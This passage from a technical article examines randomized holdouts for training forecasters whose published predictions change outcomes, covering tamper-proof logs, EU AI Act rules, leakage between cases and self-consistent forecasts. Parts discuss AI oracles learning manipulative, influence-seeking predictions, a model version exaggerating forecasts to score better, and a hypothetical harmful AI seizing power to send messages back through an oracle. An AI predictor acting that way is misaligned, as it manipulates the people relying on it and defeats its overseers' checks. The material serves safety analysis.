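A missing score can even reverse a conclusion. Bottou and colleagues found that people clicked on the second ad on a Bing results page 7.5 percent of the time when the model predicted that the first ad would be popular, and 6.2 percent when it didn't. But Bing had also logged the model's score for the second ad, and separating the ads by that score reversed the result. People clicked on low-scoring second ads 4.8 percent of the time when the first ad was predicted to be popular and 5.1 percent when it wasn't. For high-scoring second ads, the rates were 15.6 percent and 18.1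 percent. The researchers warn that an unrecorded factor might reverse the result again.

### Making the record hard to alter

An operator who can edit the log could change a forecast after the event or repeat the draw until it gives a convenient result. The usual protection against changing a forecast is to publish a fingerprint of it in advance, which is a short code that anyone can calculate from the forecast but nobody can turn back into it. But a forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so a depositor could calculate the fingerprint of each one and find the match. The operator must therefore combine the forecast with a long random number before calculating the fingerprint, and keep that number secret until revealing the forecast.

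The Decision Service makes its draws reproducible by calculating them from a code for the event and a code for the application. Engineers can then rerun any past choice to find where something went wrong. A holdout can't copy this exactly, because anyone who knew both codes could work out the draw before the predictor answered. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret number to the calculation. If the operator publishes a hash of that number before the first question arrives and reveals the number after opening the last forecast, outsiders can still check every draw.

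These methods protect entries that somebody made. They can't show that the operator left nobody off the list of recipients.

### Existing provenance tools

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a web standard for describing where data came from, could represent much of this record. Its basic elements are entities, activities and agents. The forecast would be an entity, its printing an activity and the newspaper an agent. Relations between these elements, as summarized by Dublin Core, include "used", "was derived from" and a more general one for influence. An operator could record that a depositor's withdrawal used the forecast, but would first have to find out whether it did.

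A PROV description of a label would normally trace it to the regulator's notice. This covers the history of the data about the run but not of the run itself, so a label's record could be flawless even if the forecast influenced the run. A missing link to the forecast could mean either that nobody read it or that nobody recorded who did. The operator would have to add the withholding probability and a statement that the exposure log is complete.

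Datasheets and similar documentation usually describe a whole dataset, including who collected it, how and why. A datasheet could record that the newspaper withheld 10 percent of its forecasts, but an admission decision requires information about the individual case.

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that describe who made it and how it has changed. Watermarks are patterns that a generator hides in text or images for software to detect later. Both may become more common because the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply.

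Marks can help an operator discover a leak. If a marked copy of the sealed warning about Bank A appears on a website on June 10, the operator knows to reject the label. But finding no marked copies is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a number such as 0.30 is too short to carry a watermark, and a reporter who describes the forecast in new words does not reproduce the mark.

A mark on a text also doesn't show that a reader acted on it. An exposure rule doesn't need that information, but measuring the forecast's effect still requires a holdout.

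### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness but not a newspaper's forecasts of bank runs. Many medical scores may also be high-risk, since they may qualify as medical devices.

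It is unclear how much of the problem this rule covers. The Act defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces its output, which seems to exclude labels. But *Article 15* refers only to "input", and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes feedback loops as cases where a model's outputs influence the distribution of its data. That broader reading would include influenced labels, and it suits a rule about systems that keep learning. It is also unclear whether "biased" covers a forecast like the 0.3 in the running example, which is exactly right if nobody reads it but changes the outcome when printed.

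A hospital that refits a score every five years and seeks approval for each version might also argue that its system doesn't "continue to learn". It would still have to meet the requirements in the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, which cover the training data of every high-risk system. Providers must document where the data came from and check for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. The article doesn't require them to withhold forecasts or exclude exposed cases.

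The logging duty is even less specific. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum fields only for certain biometric systems: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. These fields don't include everyone who received the output. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what other systems should record. *Article 12* doesn't mention an exposure log, though a provider could argue that monitoring a feedback loop requires one.

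None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment didn't change the wording of Articles 12 and 15, but it directs the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, so that some requirements, including those on feedback loops and logging, can be limited for those products.

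Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A lender that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could avoid the rule on feedback loops for years. The amendment doesn't make clear whether retraining the model on new outcomes would count as a significant change.

Even when the duties apply, providers may not keep the logs long enough. The storage rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the provider of a pre-eclampsia score updated it every five years but kept each log for six months, most of the exposure records would be gone before anyone needed them to choose training labels.

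## How influence leaks into withheld cases

Even if the log shows that nobody opened a sealed forecast, the predictor can still influence the outcome. A randomized holdout assumes that withholding a case's own forecast is enough to prevent this. The assumption fails when there is interference, meaning that one case's outcome depends on whether anyone released predictions for other cases or from other systems. For example, a printed warning about one bank can start a panic at another.

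### Ways around the seal

As noted earlier, influence can leak into a withheld case if another copy of the model answers the same question for a depositor or a rival developer publishes a similar forecast.

Forecasts on related questions can also reveal a sealed forecast. Suppose a region has three banks, and runs on them are independent events. The newspaper seals its forecast for Bank A but prints a 2 percent chance of a run on each of the other two, and a 33 percent chance of a run on at least one of the three. The chance of no run anywhere is then 0.67, which must equal 0.98 × 0.98 times Bank A's chance of avoiding a run. A reader can therefore calculate that Bank A's risk is about 30 percent.

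In hospitals, an alert's influence usually reaches control patients through their doctor. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, a plan for testing alerts about antipsychotic drugs, describes how a physician who learns from an alert may avoid the drugs for later patients, including those in the control group. The trial therefore randomizes physicians instead of patients. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found 23 mental-health trials that had measured how many control patients received the treatment under test. The median share was 13 percent, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5 to 33 percent.

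In the pre-eclampsia example, the risk is 60 percent without a score and 2 percent when a high score leads nearly everyone to take aspirin. If doctors treated 13 percent of the held-out patients as though they had seen a high score, the measured risk would be about 52 percent. If they treated 33 percent that way, it would be 41 percent.

Doctors don't always apply what they learn from alerts to patients whose alerts are withheld. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,060 hospital patients with acute kidney injury to two groups, and alerted doctors in only one group about drugs that might harm the kidneys. The alert's effect didn't shrink significantly the longer it ran, or among doctors who had seen more alerts, as it would have if doctors were applying the advice to everyone.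 But the alert had little influence that could leak, since doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61 percent of patients with an alert and 56 percent of those without.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without one, but they don't consider this a serious problem. They argue that if the lesson lasts, it has become part of ordinary care, and f has drifted like any other risk. This is reasonable for facts that doctors will remember, such as a warning sign they used to overlook. The argument is weaker for habits that fade once doctors stop seeing scores, because the holdout then measures care that depends on the score remaining in use.

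Withholding an alert can influence people too. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, another trial plan, rejected randomizing individual patients partly because a doctor might take a missing alert to mean that the patient didn't have the problem. Suppose a system alerts doctors to the 100 patients in every 1,000 who are at high risk, and a holdout suppresses 10 of those alerts. The doctor sees 910 patients without an alert, of whom 10, or 1.1 percent, are at high risk. Without the system, the doctor would have assumed that any patient had a 10 percent chance of being at high risk. The 10 high-risk patients without alerts may therefore get less attention than they would have without the system, which pushes their risk above f.

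The hospital can prevent this by marking every held-out patient "no score calculated", including those at low risk. Because the draw is random, 10 percent of the marked patients are at high risk, the same share as in the whole population. A newspaper could likewise print "forecast withheld by lot", but this would work only if nervous depositors believed it.

Other outcomes are shared. A newspaper can hide an election forecast from a random half of its readers, but both halves vote in the same election, which produces only one result. If the forecast's influence is proportional to the number of people who see it, half of that influence remains in the label.

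### How much a leak matters

Let s be the share of the forecast's influence that survives withholding. In the running example, the probability of a run in a withheld case is 0.3 + 0.5sp instead of 0.3. This has the same effect as the mistake covered earlier, with printed forecasts making up a share s of those scored. With repeated retraining on withheld cases, the forecast settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.5s). The forecast with the best expected score is (0.3 − 0.25s)/(1 − s), capped at 1.

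| Share of influence that survives (s) | Forecast that retraining settles at | Forecast with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.3125 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.94 | 0.566 | 1.000 |

Small leaks do little harm. With 100 withheld cases, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a leak would have to reach about a quarter before its bias was as large as the standard error. More labels reduce the standard error but not the bias, so preventing leaks matters more in large holdouts.

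Large leaks affect the two forecasts very differently. The retrained forecast rises fairly steadily and never exceeds the 0.6 that naive updating produces. The best-scoring forecast moves less at first, but it catches up at s = 0.8 and then climbs steeply, reaching 1.0 when s is about 0.93. The climb is steep because the p² term in the expected squared error, which penalizes extreme forecasts, has a coefficient of 1 − s and so shrinks toward zero as the leak grows. A holdout that stops only a fifth of the influence therefore keeps the best-scoring forecast at 0.5, but one that stops a twentieth leaves it at 1.0.

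The last column assumes that the leaked influence depends on the predictor's own forecast. That is true when readers work out a sealed forecast from the predictor's other forecasts, or when a copy of the predictor gives the same answer. But a rival's forecast stays the same whatever this predictor answers. If a rival's warning raises the chance of a run to 0.4, the label in the withheld case carries the rival's influence. This predictor's best forecast is then 0.4, and the score doesn't reward it for exaggerating or otherwise trying to influence the outcome.

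### Oracles that learn from one another

A commenter on Dai's 2019 post about counterfactual oracles pointed out that holdouts can fail when several groups each build an oracle and erase its answers at random without coordinating their draws. When one oracle's answer is erased, people still read the others', so the oracles learn from one another's influence and, the commenter argued, eventually make manipulative predictions. Another participant vaguely agreed but asked for an example, and the commenter suggested several groups' oracles predicting the stock market, where a widely believed forecast that a share will fall can make it fall.

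In the running example, suppose two newspapers use separate predictors that give the same forecasts, and depositors react fully if either paper prints one. Each paper independently withholds a random 10 percent of its forecasts. When one paper withholds a forecast, the other still prints its own 90 percent of the time, so s is 0.9 and retraining settles at about 0.545. With three papers, the other two both withhold only 1 percent of the time, and retraining settles at 0.594. In both cases, each paper's log of its own forecasts would show nothing wrong.

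The commenter was right that the labels become influenced, but whether the predictions become manipulative depends on who controls the predictors. If separate developers train them, neither predictor can improve its score by exaggerating, because the other's forecast won't move with it. Both drift to 0.545, which is bias rather than influence-seeking. But if one developer supplies both papers with copies of the same model and keeps the version that scores best, a version that always answers 0.75 beats one that always answers 0.545, with an expected squared error of 0.244 against 0.248. Uncoordinated copies are therefore more dangerous than uncoordinated rivals, but easier to fix, because one developer controls them all.

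### A/B tests with shared training data

Companies that test recommendation algorithms have studied a closely related leak. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. If the versions are algorithms that keep retraining on everyone's data, each learns from what the other recommended, so the test doesn't show how either would perform alone. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

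Signs of this leakage appeared in a recommender system with millions of users. A test had assigned each country to either the usual algorithm or a new one that recommended recent content more often. Among countries with the usual algorithm, engagement with recent content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in countries that had the new one. The usual algorithm probably learned from data about recent content that the new algorithm had generated. This evidence is a correlation across countries, so something else might have affected countries with similar tastes.

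Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, sharing data exaggerated how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data reduced this error but introduced another, because algorithms get worse with less data. Assigning clusters of similar users together avoided the second error but reduced the first one less.

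In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) tried to keep all the data by weighting it. A second model estimates how likely each record is to have come from each algorithm, and each algorithm gives more weight to records that resemble its own. Si simulated a video platform with 1.28 million users and measured each method's error in estimating a change in the share of short videos. The table shows the average error, followed by the standard deviation across 100 tests, both in percentage points.

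| Training method | Half of users get the new algorithm | A fifth of users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the data | 1.8 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.2) |
| Train each algorithm on its own data | −0.3 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.0) |
| Stop training during the test | 1.1 (0.1) | 1.3 (0.1) |
| Weight the data | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.4) |

Separate training worked well on average when the groups were equal in size, but when one group had only a fifth of users, its average error was slightly larger than with pooling. It also made ordinary significance tests unreliable. When Si compared two identical algorithms, the false positive rate for a difference in the share of short videos should have been 5 percent, but it was 94 percent with separate training and 45 percent with weighting.

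Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for an algorithm that always picks the option with the best record so far. Alone, it can get stuck on a poor choice, and its losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that tries out other options, its expected losses stay below a fixed limit, while the other algorithm bears the losses from exploring. But if an algorithm does badly because it explores too much, sharing data doesn't reverse the comparison.

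In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise for advertising auctions, in which a new model trains on an old model's record only if the two models would have chosen similar ads and the new one would not have bid much less. In a simulation, the strictest ad filter kept 22 percent of the old model's records and produced a model closer to one trained without interference than either pooling or separate training did. A live test also favored filtering, but it lasted three days and covered one advertiser. The reference model paid 19.58 in local currency per click, with a 95 percent interval from 13.33 to 32.16, which overlaps the intervals of all four alternatives.

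A forecaster shouldn't copy this filter. An advertising model needs data from a world in which it chooses the ads, so it can safely learn from another model that would have chosen the same ones. But a predictor estimating f needs data from a world in which nobody published a forecast, so a label influenced by a rival's forecast is no cleaner when the two predictors agree. Developers can still freely pool outcomes that no forecast influenced, because those labels are equally clean for every predictor.

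Even if every version trains only on its own data, the main algorithm can still influence a test. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), of the gaming company Roblox, point out that the main algorithm shapes the environment in which a small test group is measured. In one example, a new thumbnail format showed no significant benefit in tests but appeared to help after its full release, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it.

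A holdout of 10 percent has the same limitation. If banks start keeping more cash because newspapers publish forecasts, the banks in the holdout will probably do so too. Their outcomes then show the risk for a bank whose own forecast is withheld while others are published. That may be what a reader wants to know, but it isn't the risk banks would face if the predictor didn't exist.

### Withholding cases together

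The easiest way to prevent leaks between copies is to have them share a draw. Every copy calculates the draw from the same secret number and an identifier for the question, so all of them withhold the same forecasts. The share withheld stays at 10 percent, but a depositor can no longer get a withheld forecast by asking another copy.

The copies must recognize the same question in different words, such as "Will Bank A limit withdrawals?" and "Will Bank A's customers be able to get their money?" If they miss 20 percent of these matches, a second draw releases 90 percent of the forecasts they missed, so s could be as high as 0.18. Rival developers could share a draw too, but each would have to trust the others with the secret, and a developer who cheated by publishing a withheld forecast would have the only one published.

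Related questions can reveal an answer even with a shared draw, so the operator has to withhold whole families of questions, such as every question about banks in one region. Discarding each withheld case that has a related case that was printed would be simpler, but it rarely leaves enough data. If each question in a family of ten is independently withheld with 10 percent probability, the chance that a withheld question's nine relatives are also withheld is one in a billion. *Unbiased Treatment Effect Estimation under Network Interference via Neighborhood-Excluded Cross-Fitting* (2026) addresses a similar problem in networks, where excluding each case's neighbors can leave too little training data. If interference occurs only within known clusters, splitting the data by whole clusters makes those exclusions unnecessary.

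In practice, some influence crosses the boundaries between families. Suppose 20 percent of the influence on a withheld bank would survive through printed forecasts about other banks, and four fifths of that would come from forecasts about banks in the same region. Withholding the whole region reduces the surviving share, s, from 0.2 to 0.04, and retraining settles at 0.306 instead of 0.333. Brennan and colleagues derive the same pattern for A/B tests, where only links between clusters contribute to the remaining bias.

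Clustering makes the estimates less precise. The variance grows by the same factor as for correlated banks, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The table shows the effect on 1,000 withheld forecasts when f is 0.3.

| Cases per cluster (m) | Correlation (ρ) | Variance factor | Equivalent number of independent cases | Standard error |
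|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | — | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 690 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.7 | 270 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | 2.7 points |

Clustering reduces the total error, which combines bias and sampling error, only if the leak is large enough. If s is 0.2 without clustering, the bias is 3.3 points and the total error is about 3.7. Clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the total error to 1.7 if they stopped the leak completely. But if s is 0.03, the total error without clustering is 1.5 points, so the same clusters would make the estimate worse.

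Clinical trials often use a much looser standard. *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* cites a proposal that clustering is justified if the risk of contamination exceeds 30 percent. In the running example, a leak of 0.3 would make retraining settle at 0.353. Wilson and colleagues likewise cite simulations in which adding patients preserved a trial's statistical power more efficiently than switching to clusters. Adding patients makes sense for a trial that only needs to detect whether a treatment works, because contamination shrinks the difference between groups and a larger sample makes the smaller difference detectable. But a predictor trained on the control group learns the contaminated rate, however many patients there are.

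In a hospital, a cluster can be all the patients of one doctor. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors see only held-out patients and others only patients with scores, as long as whatever the second group learns doesn't carry over into the next period. They also suggest giving held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion and not telling doctors which patients are in the holdout. This would hide the absence of the real score, but doctors might act on the substitute, so its influence would replace that of the real one. According to Chislett and colleagues, how much larger a clustered holdout would need to be in practice is still an open problem.

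### Withholding everything for a while

If influence spreads too widely for clusters to contain, the operator can withhold every forecast during randomly chosen periods. This is a switchback experiment, in which a whole platform alternates between two versions. It prevents leaks between forecasts made in the same period, but forecasts from earlier periods may still have an effect. For example, if the influence of past forecasts halves each week, half of it remains in the first week without forecasts and a quarter in the second.

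| How the newspaper withholds | Average share of influence that survives | Forecast that retraining settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate weeks | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Five weeks in a row | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Five weeks in a row, discarding the first two | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Longer blocks leak less influence, but a single block may fall in an unusual month. The newspaper would also have no warnings to print if a banking crisis began during a withheld block. Brennan and colleagues note that switchbacks need a large share of a platform's traffic for a short time, which makes them unattractive to companies.

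An operator who doesn't know how influence spreads can test for it by using different withholding rates in regions that don't affect one another. Suppose the newspaper always prints 0.3, and the share of its influence that remains in withheld cases is 0.4 times the share of forecasts it prints. Runs would follow 35.4 percent of withheld forecasts where the withholding rate is 10 percent, and 33 percent where it is 50 percent. Extending a straight line through these results to a withholding rate of 100 percent gives the correct 30 percent. However, detecting the 2.4-point difference at twice its standard error requires about 3,100 independent withheld cases at each rate, and the extrapolation assumes that the effect is linear.

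Li and colleagues propose a related check for A/B tests. If moving more users to the algorithm that looks better makes overall results worse, shared data has probably reversed the comparison.

No single design is best for every kind of leak. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compares six designs by their worst performance across a list of plausible leaks. On samples of public data with simulated interference, the method selected randomizing individual users for an advertising dataset, clusters for a video dataset and time blocks for a fashion dataset. The selection also depends on how the paper weights bias, precision and cost, so an operator who mainly wants clean labels might choose differently.

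Developers can withhold an election forecast only for the election as a whole. The newspaper would have to keep its forecast from every reader until officials declared the result, and rival forecasters would have to do the same. Even if they all complied, readers would go without a forecast for the whole campaign, and the developers would gain one label. That label would show what happens without the predictors' forecasts but with polls and betting odds still public.

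## What a forecast trained on withheld cases means once published

Even a holdout with no leaks leaves a gap between the forecast and what happens once it is published. In the running example, the predictor learns to forecast a 0.3 chance of a run, and publishing that forecast raises the chance to 0.45. More training won't close this gap, because the withheld cases train the predictor to estimate the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast, and 0.3 is the correct estimate of that.

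Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, produced the same gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast was public, a company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from unread forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts didn't, because a company earns 30 percent more than a forecast that would have been correct if unread. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for the same company, but the training didn't favor it.

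### Who needs the unread answer

A regulator deciding whether to lend to a bank before the newspaper comes out needs the 30 percent figure, which describes the bank's condition apart from any panic the newspaper might cause. A depositor who withdraws money whenever the risk exceeds 40 percent needs the 45 percent figure, and would wrongly stay put after reading 30 percent. The newspaper could print "30 percent if nobody had read this", which is true but doesn't help the depositor. In *Contest* (2019), a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong concedes that a counterfactual oracle's answer may mean nothing real to its readers, since it is "about another world".

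A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because a warning is meant to get somebody to prevent the harm.

A forecast trained on withheld cases can also suit decisions about whom to treat. In the pre-eclampsia example, the doctor needs the 60 percent risk under usual care to identify patients who need more than usual care. The 2 percent risk that remains after a high score has prompted treatment would not identify them.

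A forecast trained on withheld cases predicts what happens when doctors don't see the score, so it works only if the score adds to usual care. It can be dangerous if doctors let it replace their own judgement. Zezulka and Genin discuss an example. Hospitals used to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so these patients died less often than others, and a model trained on the records predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. A holdout wouldn't correct the model, because doctors working without a score would still send these patients to intensive care.

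Suppose 24 percent of such patients die if sent home and 4 percent die if admitted to intensive care, and that doctors now follow the score alone. They admit nobody at a score of zero, everybody at 20 percent or more, and a proportional share in between.

| Score the doctors see | What the score describes | Share admitted | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Risk when doctors have no score | 20% | 20 |
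| 12% | Risk after doctors react to the score | 60% | 12 |
| 24% | Risk if sent home | 100% | 4 |

Only the 12 percent score comes true, and it leads to eight more deaths per 100 patients than admitting everyone. Zezulka and Genin reject this kind of "middling" forecast for that reason and argue that doctors need the risk under each treatment. The 24 percent risk for patients sent home can't be estimated from the withheld cases, because none of those patients went home.

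### Objections to learning from the withheld cases

Training on withheld cases never penalizes an error in a printed forecast, so printed forecasts could be wrong by any amount. If every printed forecast above 25 percent set off a panic, printing a forecast of 30 percent would make a run certain, and 30 percent would still score best in training. Defenders of the design reply that training doesn't select the predictor for causing panics, so its forecasts should cause them only by accident. That is a reason to expect fewer harmful forecasts, but it doesn't limit the harm from any one of them. The newspaper can at least measure the effect of printing by comparing how often runs follow withheld and printed forecasts. With 100 withheld forecasts and 900 printed ones, the difference between a run rate of 30 percent when withheld and 45 percent when printed is about three times its standard error.

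People may also react to a withheld forecast, as doctors may react to a missing alert. Suppose a blank space in the newspaper alarms some depositors and raises their bank's risk to 0.35. The predictor learns 0.35, and the newspaper then prints that distorted figure for the nine in ten banks whose depositors saw no blank. Withholding very rarely could make this worse, since people who lose one answer in a million may assume that the system has broken down and act on that belief. The Scientist AI's guardrail has a related limit, because Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious choice. They say that situations where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis.

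Some events would leave no label. A participant in Armstrong's contest noted that an oracle can't learn to predict disasters severe enough to disable it or the system that scores it. If a financial crash closed the newspaper, nobody would record the outcomes of the newspaper's sealed forecasts, and the surviving records would make crashes look rarer than they are.

Another objection is that people who don't get an answer may ask again. Suppose that whenever the draw withholds a forecast, the editors consult a second predictor, which has its own 10 percent chance of withholding. The second predictor answers 0.3, and the newspaper prints that answer nine times in ten. Runs then occur in the first predictor's withheld cases at a rate of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.435, so the first predictor learns 0.435 instead of 0.3. If the editors kept asking the same predictor until they got an answer, every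 case would end with a printed forecast, and retraining would settle at 0.6, as if there were no holdout.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. The operator could instead score a forecast only if the draws also withheld every later answer, but with five attempts and a 10 percent withholding rate, that happens once in 100,000 cases.

### Planning for a missing answer

A ban on asking again is easier to keep if people have agreed beforehand what they will do without the answer. In one of Armstrong's examples, programmers ask an oracle what Google's share price will be in a month. If they don't see the answer, they don't ask any oracle that question again for a month. A contest participant suggested "erasure insurance", which would compensate clients for missing answers. The newspaper could set money aside to refund subscribers, so that its editors would feel less pressure to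 break the rule.

The plan for what to do when the oracle's answer is withheld can also determine what that answer is about. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is withheld, because otherwise there is no result to score.

Armstrong applies this to choosing which research team to fund. The funders commit that if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will fund two teams at random for a year and compare them. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. The test is fair but slow. With 20 teams, the random pair includes the oracle's choice one time in ten. If the draw also withholds one answer in ten, only one question in 100 tests the oracle's choice.

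In a more ambitious entry, people commit that, after a week without an answer, they will write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. Its answer could contain scientific results or the locations of disasters, but only if people would carry out the plan. The participant who proposed this warned that a harmful AI could come to power during the silent period and write the message itself. The oracle would then deliver its prediction of that message to people in the world where the AI hadn't yet appeared.

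A chain of such predictions could carry a message back from much further in the future. A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles during the period the withheld prediction covers. This breaks the chain, but a harmful message could still travel back a single step.

### Adding the effect of publication

To tell readers what will happen, the newspaper could start with the unread forecast and add the effect of printing it, estimated by comparing printed and withheld cases. In the running example, this gives a corrected forecast of 0.45, but that is also wrong because printing that number changes the probability again.

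Adding the effect of publication once is enough only if that effect doesn't depend on the number printed. If every warning added 12 percentage points, whatever number it gave, the newspaper could print 0.42 and be right. Otherwise it has to solve for a forecast that already includes its own effect, which here is 0.6.

An imperfect estimate of the effect can still help. If the newspaper thought each point of forecast added 0.4 points of risk instead of 0.5, it would print 0.50, and the true probability would be 0.55. If it thought each point added 0.6, it would print 0.75, and the true probability would be 0.675. These errors of 5 and 7.5 points are smaller than the 15-point error from printing 0.3. The newspaper also has the unread forecast, so it can tell that half of the 60 percent risk comes from its own warning.

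### Forecasts that stay true once published

Bengio and colleagues make this kind of solution a condition for releasing the Scientist AI's forecasts. A released forecast q should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the event and x is what the predictor knows. The scaffold, the software around the predictor, tries different values of q. For each one, it asks what the probability would be after release, and looks for a value that matches. In the running example, 0.3 fails because the predictor returns 0.45, and 0.6 passes. Naive updating also ends at 0.6, but the scaffold can find it without publishing a series of wrong forecasts first, provided that the predictor understands how depositors react.

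There may be several values that match. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of the bank-run example in which publishing p makes the probability of a run

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This equals p at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining would reach 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6, and 0.9 from any above it. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both perfectly calibrated once published and have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so neither measure gives a reason to prefer one. But the choice determines whether one in ten such banks suffers a run or nine in ten do.

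Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the scaffold rather than the predictor, and require the choice to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, which would select 0.1. In practice, the people who write and approve the criteria make the decision. Few would object to them preventing a bank run, but if forecasts of either 30 or 70 percent for an election candidate would come true, the same people would be influencing the election.

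Zezulka and Genin warn that readers may stop cooperating once they suspect that somebody chose a forecast for its effects. In their hypothetical example, Austrian caseworkers in Graz reserve job training for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. To help women get places, the forecasters rate more of them as moderate-risk. The caseworkers notice the change, assume the ratings are too low, and start reserving places for people rated low-risk, who are more often men. The newspaper's self-consistent forecast of 0.1 is easier to defend than these ratings because it is accurate. But if depositors learned that 0.9 would have been equally accurate, they might stop trusting the newspaper, and 0.1 might no longer be accurate.

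The guardrail can also block a self-consistent forecast. In the running example, releasing 0.6 raises the odds of a run from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5, so a guardrail that allowed at most a doubling would block it. Releasing 0.3 would multiply the odds by 1.9, which is within the limit, but that forecast would be wrong once published.

Sometimes no forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that at least one matching forecast always exists if the probability changes continuously with the forecast, and exactly one if the probability always moves by at most a fixed fraction of any change in the forecast. Policies with thresholds can break continuity. Suppose the government guarantees deposits whenever the published forecast of a bank run is 50 percent or higher. The risk of a run is 10 percent with the guarantee and 70 percent without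 it, so every forecast below 50 percent is too low and every forecast of 50 percent or higher is too high.

In such cases, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release a forecast as close as possible to the true risk. Among whole percentages, that is 49, which is 21 points too low. A forecast of 50 misses by 40 points, but it triggers the guarantee, which cuts the risk from 70 percent to 10. The scaffold's criteria must therefore specify how much accuracy to give up for a better outcome.

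### A forecast for each response

The newspaper could forecast the risk of a run under each response by depositors instead of choosing a single number. Suppose a run has a 20 percent chance if depositors stay calm and an 80 percent chance if many start to withdraw. With no forecast, many withdraw one time in six, so the risk is the original 30 percent. After the newspaper prints a forecast of 60 percent, many withdraw two times in three, so the risk rises to 60 percent. Publication changes how often depositors withdraw, but both conditional forecasts stay correct.

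These forecasts are most useful to someone who controls the response. Zezulka and Genin point out that a caseworker could take "high risk of long-term unemployment" to mean either that a person needs help or that help would be wasted. Separate forecasts with and without job training would show whether the training would help, and people with different aims could use the same figures. In Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programs, although they stood to gain the most. Giving those workers priority would narrow the gap between men and women without raising average long-term unemployment.

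Conditional forecasts require data on every response. A thousand withheld bank forecasts would include about 167 cases with heavy withdrawals, but depositors may have withdrawn because of rumors missing from the records. If so, the forecast would treat risk that was already there as an effect of the withdrawals. Rewarding a predictor for conditional forecasts can also distort the decision, as in decision markets. Rubi Hudson has studied this problem.

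The conditional forecasts don't tell the public how likely each condition is once the forecasts are published. A depositor who knows that the risk is 20 percent if other depositors stay calm and 80 percent if they don't still has to guess what the others will do, and they may be reacting to the same forecasts.

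## Whether clean labels stop a predictor from seeking influence

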